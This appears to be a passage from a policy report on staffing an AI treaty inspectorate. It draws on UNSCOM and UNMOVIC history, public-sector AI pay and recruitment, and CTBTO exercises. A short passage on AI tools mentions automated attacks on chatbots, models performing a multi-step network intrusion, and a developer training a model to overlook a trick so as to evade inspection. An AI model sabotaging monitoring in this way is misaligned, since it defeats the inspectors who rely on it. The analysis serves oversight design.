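In 1991 the UN Security Council wanted inspectors in Iraq at once, and many of its members expected the job to take no more than a year. The few people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk came from very few countries. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had no approved budget, and in October its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, reported that he still had no guaranteed money and could offer only short-term posts. Governments therefore lent and paid almost all the staff, at headquarters in New York and on the inspection teams. They also supplied six helicopters with crews and a fleet of vehicles, and the United States provided a U-2 surveillance aircraft.

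Borrowing staff let UNSCOM deploy very quickly. Its first team reached Iraq within two months, whereas the IAEA's introductory course alone takes six. But only the chief inspectors were trained beforehand, for three days in Bahrain, while everyone else learned on the job.

According to UNMOVIC, many countries lent their best experts at first and less experienced people later. The same inspectors were not always available for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that others already knew. A small core of experts stayed on and preserved some of this knowledge. After 1994, however, headquarters staff were so busy preparing inspections that they had little time to analyse the results.

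UNSCOM still achieved a lot. In early 1999 a panel under Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, reviewed its work. According to Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999), UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. It had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of their ingredients. It had also exposed a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995, and ordered the destruction of the main production plant, Al Hakam.

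The panel was not fully independent, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, later told the Security Council that Iraq itself had declared almost all the weapons that were destroyed before 1998 (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003). Much of UNSCOM's work therefore consisted of safely disposing of weapons that Iraq had admitted to having.

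Iraq's biological programme is better evidence that borrowed experts could find something hidden, because UNSCOM collected enough proof to make Iraq admit part of it. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the programmes that UNSCOM and the IAEA uncovered went well beyond what outsiders had suspected. However, Iraq had not accounted for 550 shells filled with mustard agent or for about 500 aerial bombs, and UNSCOM was not satisfied with Iraq's declarations about the nerve agent VX.

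### The dispute over American intelligence

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in The Boston Globe, described an operation to track Saddam's movements by listening to the units that guarded him. The Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped with eavesdropping (quoted in Duodu, 1999, *Don't lose heart, Kofi Annan*). Annan's spokesman rejected this account of Annan's thinking the same day (United Nations, 1999, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story*). The newspapers also reported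 that the information had helped Washington choose targets for the December strikes.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, denied that his inspectors were spies, saying "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999) reports that American officials acknowledged that the United States had received information about Iraq from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

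The Clinton administration also confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material on banned weapons and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between the two, because the same organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime.

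In February Scott Ritter, an American former UNSCOM inspector, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with the commission as early as 1992 and that Washington had placed spies on inspection teams, according to IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1999). In March The Washington Post described an operation in which American agents posing as inspectors had spied on Iraq's military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Annan, Butler and Ekéus denied knowing of the operation, Springer reported.

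By then, nobody seriously disputed that the United States had learned things through UNSCOM's work that it did not share with UNSCOM. People disagreed about how much the commission's leaders knew, whether the United States had deliberately used the inspections for its own purposes, and whether it had used the information to guide the air strikes.

The inspectors had already left Iraq, but the controversy made their return less likely. According to Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, officials and diplomats at the UN thought the reports of spying were reducing any chance that the inspection system would survive. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term.

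Hiring inspectors directly would not have prevented all of this. The United States obtained the extra material partly because it supplied the equipment and saw the intercepts first, which a government can do no matter who pays the inspectors. Monitoring by an AI secretariat could also expose military secrets, because one data centre may run both a forbidden training job and a country's military software. The secretariat could accept donated monitoring devices, but its own staff should control them, and the donor should receive no copy of the data.

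### The General Assembly's limits on free staff

UN members were already arguing about borrowed staff in other departments before the Iraq reports appeared. In March 1997 the UN had 442 people on loan at no charge, according to a record of a budget debate (United Nations, 1997). Tanzania, speaking for developing countries and China, called the system a threat to the UN's international character. Cuba accused some governments of lending people to infiltrate the secretariat and obtain sensitive information. The European Union replied that prosecutors at the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia could not have achieved their results without borrowed staff.

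The debate was also about money. The United States feared that converting loaned positions into paid posts would exceed the budget ceiling, and it would not accept that. Tanzania complained that some of the countries pressing hardest for a smaller budget were also defending the use of free staff.

The UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, adopted in September 1997, set the limits mentioned earlier. The Secretary-General may not seek free staff to save money, and may accept them only for very specialised work that nobody in the organisation can do, or as temporary, urgent help with a new or expanded task. Free staff have the same duties as regular staff, including the duty to take no instructions from governments.

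The limits soon reduced the number of people in the restricted category, from 334 at the end of March (United Nations, 1997) to 204 at the start of November. Of those, 130 worked in peacekeeping and 52 at the Yugoslavia tribunal (United Nations, *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat*, 1997). The Secretary-General planned to end all loans outside the two permitted cases by the end of 1999.

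UNSCOM was exempt because the United Nations counted its borrowed staff in a separate category, alongside interns and junior experts. It therefore kept borrowing staff until the Security Council replaced it, even though divided loyalties could do the most harm in an inspectorate.

The exception for urgent help with new tasks would cover the borrowed inspectors that an AI treaty might need in its first year or two. The treaty would have to fund the permanent posts from the start, because members used to free inspectors might later refuse to pay for them.

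### Employed inspectors and oil money

The Security Council created UNMOVIC in Resolution 1284 of December 1999. Eleven members voted in favour and none against, but Malaysia and three of the five permanent members (China, France and Russia) abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). The resolution called for international civil servants from as many countries as possible, and the detailed plan followed much of the Amorim panel's advice.

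| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Lent and paid by governments | UN employees, plus a roster of experts on short UN contracts |
| Free experts | The usual arrangement | Only in special cases, with the chairman's approval |
| Choice of staff | Expertise first, with a spread of countries where possible | More weight on a wide spread of countries |
| Training before inspections | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for everyone |
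| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly bought or hired |
| Foreign intelligence | Close cooperation with a few governments | Received by one office, with nothing sent back |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then oil revenue from 1996 | Oil revenue |

The oil money came from a programme that Iraq accepted in 1996. Under international sanctions, Iraq could sell oil only if buyers paid into an account held by the UN. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, 0.8% of the proceeds went to weapons inspections, or $8 million for each $1 billion of oil sold. The rest paid for humanitarian supplies (72%), war reparations (25%) and the UN's administrative costs (2.2%).

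Iraq could not withhold the inspectors' share of the revenue from oil it had already sold, because it never held the money. But it could refuse to sell oil, as it had in effect done for the five years before 1996, and the Council had to renew the programme every six months. Because the income depended on oil sales rather than on the number of inspections, UNMOVIC could pay and train people for more than two years while Iraq kept them out. An AI treaty could hardly copy this arrangement, since no international body controls the export earnings of the United States or China.

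UNMOVIC had to rebuild much of its expertise. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, according to the United Nations (2000), and the rest had to compete with other candidates for the new posts. UNMOVIC eventually kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Both commissions struggled to find experts on missile engineering and industrial fermentation, as well as interpreters who understood technical terms and Iraqi jargon.

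Iraq finally admitted the inspectors on 27 November 2002. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003), by the end of February 2003 it had 202 people from 60 countries in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors, and another 75 professional staff at headquarters. UNMOVIC had trained 380 people, between four and five for each inspector then in Iraq. The ratio might have fallen in a longer mission, but a roster clearly needs many more people than will be deployed from it.

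UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspectors had visited before, until it withdrew on 18 March 2003. If there had been 84 inspectors in Iraq throughout, each inspection would have taken about 13 inspector-days, including rest days, compared with the IAEA's average of 4.6 field days. Early AI inspections could also take longer than the IAEA's, because inspectors would be seeing most data centres for the first time.

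### What UNMOVIC found and what was there

Iraq almost always gave UNMOVIC prompt access, and the inspectors saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. They found a few empty chemical warheads, but no significant stocks of old weapons and no sign that Iraq was continuing or reviving its banned programmes. UNMOVIC had more difficulty getting interviews. It asked to speak to 28 Iraqis without government observers, and at first all of them refused.

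UNMOVIC's most important finding concerned the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared. The commission had its own staff, but it asked experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States to help with the difficult technical assessment. They concluded that the missile could fly further than 150 kilometres, and the commission ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of them by the time inspections stopped. The mix of countries made the result harder to dismiss as one government's opinion. An AI secretariat could use similar panels to judge disputed training runs.

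The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 19 March 2003. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Its 2004 report, overseen by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The later search therefore supported UNMOVIC's findings, but UNMOVIC had never declared Iraq free of banned weapons. Its inspections had not shortened the list of missing items, and Blix told the Security Council that the items might have been destroyed or well hidden. He also warned against assuming that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". The commission's staff thought more time would have allowed greater confidence. However, Iraq had destroyed many weapons and records in 1991 without inspectors present, so even a highly skilled staff could not have checked everything.

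### How much did staffing matter?

Critics argued that UNMOVIC gave up too much. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, objected that the new design emphasised supervising the chairman more than controlling Iraq. It also reported that some Council members wanted to please Iraq by keeping experienced arms-control specialists out, and that Blix was resisting them. Such members can cite a rule favouring wide recruitment as a respectable reason to exclude the most capable inspectors.

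The shortage of experience caused problems. UNMOVIC separated analysis from field work so that analysts would have time to think, and planned to rotate people between the two, but both sides competed for the same few experienced staff. A more basic problem was photography. UNSCOM at first sent a professional photographer with its teams, but both commissions later let inspectors take their own pictures, some of which were blurred, unlabelled and almost useless as evidence.

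UNMOVIC also lost some information by refusing to share intelligence. It could ask governments to clarify what they had provided but told them nothing in return. Its staff later conceded that this may have discouraged some governments, which want to know whether their information was useful. About a dozen countries still provided information, and inspectors used much of it. The amount lost cannot be measured because governments do not usually disclose that they have withheld information.

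UNMOVIC's staff defended the changes on grounds of legitimacy. They said the teams came from so many countries that Iraq could not accuse all of them of having a hidden agenda, and that people from different backgrounds sometimes corrected each other's judgements. The commission was assessing itself, but its argument is plausible, since Iraq had earlier banned American inspectors for a time. However, UNMOVIC's independence did not persuade the American and British governments to wait for more inspections.

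UNSCOM and UNMOVIC differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of staffing. The Iraqi government had large programmes to hide from UNSCOM but little left by the time of UNMOVIC, which worked while American and other troops gathered nearby. Those troops may explain UNMOVIC's prompt access better than its staff contracts do. UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's files and could buy satellite images showing details as small as 60 centimetres, whereas UNSCOM had relied on governments for such images. Because UNMOVIC never faced a large hidden programme, there is no way to tell from its record whether employed inspectors would have found one.

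The difference in speed between the two commissions is partly misleading, because UNMOVIC's long wait was due to Iraq refusing to admit inspectors, not to slow hiring. Still, UNSCOM started quickly despite having neither a budget nor a trained staff. This is good evidence that governments can lend inspectors quickly when they agree on the task, but weaker evidence that they would do so for an AI treaty that subjected their own companies to inspection.

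According to UNMOVIC, Iraq stopped some hidden missile projects once UNSCOM's monitoring was fully operating, and resumed banned missile work while inspectors were absent between 1999 and 2002. If so, having competent inspectors in the country mattered more than who employed them. An AI treaty that delayed inspections until it had an ideal staff might therefore do worse than one that started with borrowed staff and replaced them on a fixed schedule.

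Both commissions used encryption that a member state had helped to provide. They knew that a few advanced countries might be able to read their messages, but they accepted the risk because they mainly needed to keep their plans secret from Iraq. An AI secretariat would inspect some of those countries, so before planning its first surprise visit, it would need secure communications that none of them had supplied and staff who could maintain them.

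## Pay and hiring records for AI and chip experts in public bodies

Most of the experts UNSCOM borrowed already worked for governments. But most of the people an AI secretariat needs work for companies, so it would have to compete with those companies on pay and hiring speed. Britain, the European Union and the United States have been trying to bring such people into public service since 2023, and their records are the closest evidence on whether a treaty body could do the same.

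### Pay before and after tax

UN salaries look low beside corporate ones partly because the UN publishes them after tax. The International Civil Service Commission's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives 2026 salaries net of staff assessment, an internal charge that replaces national income tax. Most countries don't tax UN salaries. The United States taxes its own citizens on theirs, but UN organisations usually reimburse them.

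UN staff also get a post adjustment, a supplement for the cost of living in the city where they work:

net pay = net base salary × (1 + multiplier ÷ 100)

The lowest salary at grade P-5, for senior specialists, is $103,165, which an illustrative post adjustment multiplier of 50 raises to about $155,000. An increase in base salary doesn't necessarily raise total pay. When base salaries rose by 1.6% in January 2026, the International Civil Service Commission cut the post adjustment index by the same percentage.

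The table compares UN pay with pay at three public bodies that recruit AI experts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its pay bands come from its 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the office's 2025 salaries and the figure for AI companies. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives the federal pay ceiling.

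| Employer and post | Yearly pay | Tax and extras |
|---|---|---|
| UN, P-3 (usual grade of an IAEA inspector) | $71,335–92,127 | After tax; post adjustment is extra |
| UN, P-4 | $86,027–108,485 | After tax; post adjustment is extra |
| UN, P-5 | $103,165–126,441 | After tax; post adjustment is extra |
| UN, D-1 (junior director) | $117,953–145,310 | After tax; post adjustment is extra |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–145,000 (about $87,000–195,000) | Before British tax; employer's pension contribution is extra |
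| EU AI Office | $55,000–120,000 | EU tax but no national tax; some staff get an expatriation allowance |
| US federal government | Up to about $250,000 | Before American tax |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | Often $1 million or more | Before tax; includes shares |
| Nvidia, median employee, fiscal year 2025 | About $301,000 | Before tax; includes shares |

British income tax and national insurance take about £56,000 of AISI's top salary of £145,000. That leaves about £89,000 (roughly $119,000) before pension contributions, which is less than a P-5 salary with the illustrative post adjustment. A secretariat paying on the UN scale could therefore pay its senior specialists at least as well as AISI, which has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

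The EU AI Office pays less than either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, a contract employee with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner took home about €4,670 a month in 2024, or €6,170 with two small children as well. Many recruits to AI jobs are too young to benefit from the family allowances.

No public employer pays nearly as much as the leading AI companies. New PhDs who join these companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal employees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. That cap is just under $200,000, so a new PhD may earn nearly $400,000. Transformer reports pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for a few people. The Nvidia median covers the company's entire workforce, and its chip security experts probably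 earn more.

### Why UN pay doesn't follow the technology industry

The UN sets professional salaries by the Noblemaire principle, named after the chairman of a League of Nations committee in the early 1920s. The principle ties salaries to those of the best-paid national civil service, so that an international body can recruit from every member state. The UN has always used the American federal service for this comparison. It tries to keep the net pay of its professional staff in New York 10 to 20% above that of federal employees in similar jobs in Washington.

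The formula leaves out private employers. If AI companies doubled their salaries, UN pay would not change unless the US government raised federal pay in response. The federal service is losing the competition for AI experts, so a UN scale based on federal pay is also uncompetitive.

UN pay depends on grade rather than occupation. An accountant and a machine-learning researcher at the same step of grade P-4 earn the same base salary, although the researcher could earn many times more in industry. Raising the whole scale to attract the researcher would overpay the accountant.

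### How AISI recruited

British departments normally have to fill posts through open competition. In 2024 AISI told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that its candidates were used to starting work a week after applying (*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). The Commission let AISI skip open competition for a small number of technical posts, provided it put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission raised the number once AISI had shown that it followed the rules, and it publishes the most senior exceptions. AISI's own hiring process has up to six stages and probably takes longer than a week.

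The AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays outside the usual civil service scale, by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Across all levels, the allowance adds between 63% and 101% to base pay. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension but nothing on the allowance, which saves it about £20,000 a year on each person at the top level. It was willing to pay more for a research director, according to its 2025 advert, *Research Director*.

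By August 2025, less than two years after its launch, AISI had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. If total headcount is still around 250, the budget comes to about $355,000 per employee. This is close to the $300,000 that Harris and Deb's plan implies, although AISI's budget also covers research grants.

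Growth in technical staff has slowed, and keeping senior people seems to be difficult. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes Geoffrey Irving, who came from DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In October 2026 the institute's *Current openings* included a call for people interested in the research director's job. The institute has also advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to work on pay and retention, which it calls top priorities for its leaders. The advert mentions "non-standard reward approaches", so the technical allowance has apparently not solved the problem.

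### Recruitment in Brussels and Washington

The EU AI Office opened in 2024 and hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds that year. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by December, for a total of about 160. Some months later it had just over 140, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds.

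Two of the office's most important posts, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were still empty in autumn 2025. Applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two employees left for AISI in 2025, though the office had also hired a specialist from there.

The European Commission has not fixed the delay in hiring. In July 2026, its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts to be filled during 2027, if the budget allows. Applications closed in September, so a successful candidate could wait four to fifteen months to start. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six years. Applicants must take a general EU recruitment test and know a second EU language, neither of which shows whether they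 can evaluate an AI model.

CAISI's problem is as much political as financial. The Associated Press reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Institute for Progress puts its operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give it a permanent legal basis, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

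In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

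So much upheaval makes it hard to tell how much low pay contributed to the departures. The upheaval does suggest that a treaty should protect specialists' posts as well as their salaries, since few people would leave a secure, well-paid job for an office whose leadership might change every few months.

### Why some people accepted less money

Many AISI employees turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some called their time there a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and now leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said he believed getting the technology right was important and that government had a role in it.

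AISI offers researchers opportunities that are hard to buy elsewhere. They can test models before release, publish, work with outside researchers and advise the prime minister's office. They also have priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received access, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

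A treaty secretariat could offer some of what attracts staff to AISI. Its staff would see more than AISI's do, because companies don't tell AISI how they train their models, while treaty inspectors would have a right to ask. But the inspectors could publish little of what they learned, and some researchers would dislike policing companies that AISI treats as partners. The desire to serve one's own country might also motivate staff less in an international body, though the chance to prevent a dangerous race could replace it for some people.

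These accounts come from people who took the job. They show that public bodies can fill a few hundred posts with people willing to earn less, but not how many more such people exist or how long they will stay.

### Where the pay gap is widest

A secretariat needs several kinds of experts, only some of whom command exceptionally high pay. The gaps in the table are estimates based on the salaries above and on which other employers hire these experts.

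| Skill | Work in the secretariat | Main competitors | Likely pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier machine-learning research | Review training code and judge disputed runs | AI developers | Very wide, often several times UN pay |
| Chip and firmware security | Look for tampering in chips and in the low-level software that controls them | Chip makers, cloud companies, intelligence agencies | Wide |
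| Data-centre engineering | Check power, cooling and network links | Cloud and construction companies | Moderate, wider during a building boom |
| Accountancy | Match chip inventories to invoices | Audit firms, banks | Small |
| Inspection practice | Plan visits, check seals, interview staff | Other treaty bodies, national regulators | Little or none |

AISI's pay supports this ranking. It advertised the pay and retention job at an ordinary civil service salary of £44,620, slightly below the base pay of a researcher at its second-lowest technical level. But machine-learning researchers also get an allowance, which roughly doubles base pay at that level.

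The pay gap is widest for frontier researchers, but hardware-security specialists could be harder to replace. Several universities and many companies teach people to train models, but finding a hidden change in a chip's firmware usually requires access to confidential designs. The European Commission's 2026 call puts AI chip experts in the same contract grade as machine-learning specialists. Using one grade is simple to administer but may attract too few of either.

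Government demand for these experts will probably grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress in 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would need almost the same skills as treaty inspectors, and the US government could offer them work closer to home. If CAISSI received Obernolte's $100 million and spent $300,000 on each expert, it could employ about 330 people, more than AISI's entire staff. Some of them could later bring their experience to a secretariat, but in its first years the secretariat would compete with CAISSI for staff.

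### A separate pay scale

A new treaty body doesn't have to use UN salaries. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, sets its own pay and periodically compares it with pay at the employers it recruits from. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund include private firms in their comparisons. Both cover much of their running costs with income from lending, so their members don't have to pay for higher salaries through yearly dues, but an AI secretariat would have no such income.

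If the secretariat needed 40 machine-learning researchers and 40 hardware-security specialists, paying each of them $500,000 tax-free instead of $155,000 would cost an extra $27.6 million a year. This increase is about 4% of the €550 million estimated earlier for a force of 800 inspectors. The higher salaries would still be below the highest corporate offers, but close to what many experienced specialists earn after tax.

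The specialists' salaries could be a bigger problem politically than financially. Each specialist would earn almost three times the net base salary of a UN under-secretary-general ($173,372). Governments that wanted to freeze the budget could point to this pay, and inspectors doing harder physical work for a third of the money might resent it.

An allowance like AISI's would be easier to defend. Doubling the pay of the same 80 people would cost $12.4 million a year, and the secretariat could lower the allowance for new recruits if market salaries fell. If member states approved allowances one by one, they could punish an inspector who had embarrassed them. To protect the secretariat's independence, the treaty should fix the allowance bands and let the director-general assign people to them.

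### Fellowships and outside contracts

Short fellowships suit people who would accept lower pay for a year or two but not for a career. AISI, for example, asks research directors to stay for at least 12 months. But if an inspectorate's fellows needed seven months of training before their first visit, as IAEA inspectors do, a 12-month fellowship at $155,000 would buy only five months of inspections, at $31,000 a month. A two-year fellowship would lower the cost to about $18,000 a month. One-year fellows would be more useful at headquarters, where they could build analysis tools without waiting for a state to accept them as inspectors.

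Almost every fellow would expect to return to industry, so the conflict of interest that comes with any short contract would be at its worst. They might also take back knowledge of how the secretariat selects sites. Fellows could write and test software on artificial data while permanent employees handled real inspection plans.

Outside contracts avoid long commitments, and partnerships with companies give a small public body access to staff it could not afford to employ. CAISSI worked with the company Scale on DualChem, a test of the chemical risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test is meant to help government agencies. CAISSI also uses guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

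A contractor who charged $1 million a year would cost $250,000 for three months, more than a P-5 employee costs for a full year. That is reasonable for a rare problem but expensive for routine work, and the contractor's knowledge leaves when the contract ends. Contractors can also have conflicts of interest through their owners. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A treaty secretariat that hired a company like Scale would have to keep it off cases involving its owner or its owner's competitors, which would be most of the important AI cases.

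### Newcomers and AI tools

Davies's career suggests that a secretariat doesn't need industry veterans in every technical post. It could hire recent graduates at grade P-2, where salaries start at about $84,000 a year with the illustrative post adjustment, and train them for two years. If half of them then left for industry, the secretariat would have spent about $336,000 on trainee salaries for each one who stayed, before that person started full work. Teachers and computing time would cost extra. The trainees would have few prior loyalties to companies, but companies might offer them several times their salary as soon as they finished training.

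Training newcomers would also help with nationality. Graduates from countries without frontier developers could gain skills that they can't get at home, and neither the United States nor China could easily dismiss them as the other's agents. They would still need senior colleagues to teach them, so the secretariat would need fewer expensive specialists but couldn't do without them.

AI tools could further reduce the need for staff. AISI already uses automated attacks, including one that sends a chatbot thousands of questions to find a weakness. It also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Similar tools could search training code for forbidden methods, compare logs with declared computation or test firmware for faults. People would then check the suspicious cases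 and a random sample of the rest.

A secretariat that spent $5 million a year on such tools would break even if they replaced the work of about 32 P-5 staff. But the best models come from the companies it would inspect. A developer could, in principle, train a model to overlook a particular trick, and sending confidential code to a model on the developer's servers would show that developer what inspectors were examining. The secretariat should run the models on its own machines and compare results from rival developers' models. It would need some of its most expensive experts to check that the tools worked.

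### Shares and later jobs

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest than a former salary does. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI, a decision he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a stake worth $10,000 at the first valuation would be worth $2.25 million at the second. For many specialists, giving up shares would cost far more than the difference in salary.

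A secretariat should still require its staff to sell shares in AI developers, chip makers and large cloud companies, because an inspection report could affect the share prices. It could give them more time to sell shares in private companies, which may have no ready buyer. Member states could also let recruits postpone the tax on a forced sale, as the United States does for some federal officials. Compensating recruits for the gains they give up would cost too much.

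A British dispute in 2026 shows why a secretariat needs clear rules on outside jobs before a case arises. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and the government let him stay on when he took a senior role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers what checks they had made and whether any conflict was too serious to manage by having him step aside from particular decisions. Clifford soon resigned from ARIA, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

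Recusal would work even less well in an AI inspectorate, because an employee with ties to one developer, like a contractor owned by one, would have to avoid most of the important cases. The treaty should therefore ban all outside jobs in the industry. The paid waiting period suggested earlier for departing staff would cost little compared with the damage from one inspector who softened a finding to get a job. If the 80 specialists stayed for four years on average, about 20 would leave each year, and paying each $155,000 during a year's wait would cost $3.1 million annually.

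### Nationality and security checks

The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that he knew of no fixed quota, only a political wish for diversity. Another department of the European Commission sought a "geographically balanced pool of candidates" in a notice (2026). AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. This difference probably helps explain why AISI grew faster, although it also started with more than twice as much money and is in London, where many AI experts already live.

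A treaty with worldwide membership would have a larger pool of candidates than the EU, but its members would care even more about the balance of nationalities. The secretariat could set nationality limits for the whole technical staff rather than for each team, so that a small group of chip specialists wouldn't need a member from every region. It could also open a technical office in a city with many AI companies, instead of asking everyone to move to Vienna or The Hague.

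Security vetting can cancel out fast recruitment. CISA, America's cyber defence agency, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance in September 2026, according to its acting head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AISI can appoint many people after basic checks, but the two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten.

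An international secretariat has no police or intelligence service to investigate applicants. If it relied on governments for clearance, they could quietly block people they disliked, and a Chinese engineer who had worked for years in California might satisfy neither Washington nor Beijing. The secretariat would do better to check identity, employment and finances itself, start new recruits on work that involves no secrets, and widen their access gradually. Governments could still refuse to admit an inspector, but they would not control whom the secretariat employed.

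## Inspector training courses and field exercises

Even a secretariat that hires good people needs to test whether they can detect cheating. Real inspections are a poor test because inspectors seldom learn what they missed. For example, nobody could check UNMOVIC's findings until Iraq had been invaded and searched again. In a mock inspection, the organisers hide the evidence themselves, so they can compare it with what the inspectors report.

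The CTBTO depends heavily on such exercises, because its treaty is not in force and its inspectors have never carried out a real inspection.

### How a mock inspection works

The CTBTO's largest rehearsals, called integrated field exercises, combine nearly every part of an inspection. Outside experts write a scenario about a suspected nuclear test and choose the evidence to plant. The inspection team knows only what a real team would know. A host team plays the officials of the accused state, who escort the inspectors and argue with them. A control team knows the full scenario, supplies artificial data and keeps both teams within it, while evaluators watch everyone.

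The treaty sets the rules of access. Thirty of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, and the inspectors must arrive within six days. Up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days, including extensions. They start with the least intrusive methods, such as flights and photographs. The host may close off areas of up to four square kilometres, and the two sides then negotiate over what the inspectors can see, a process called managed access. The inspectors report facts, and governments decide whether the treaty has been violated.

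The CTBTO has held three of these exercises. The table draws on Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* for Kazakhstan and on the CTBTO for Jordan. It draws on Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) and Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) for Namibia.

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
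|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 200 | 364 | About 250 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Search area | 1,000 km² | Nearly 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| Length | About a month in the field | Five weeks | Six weeks |
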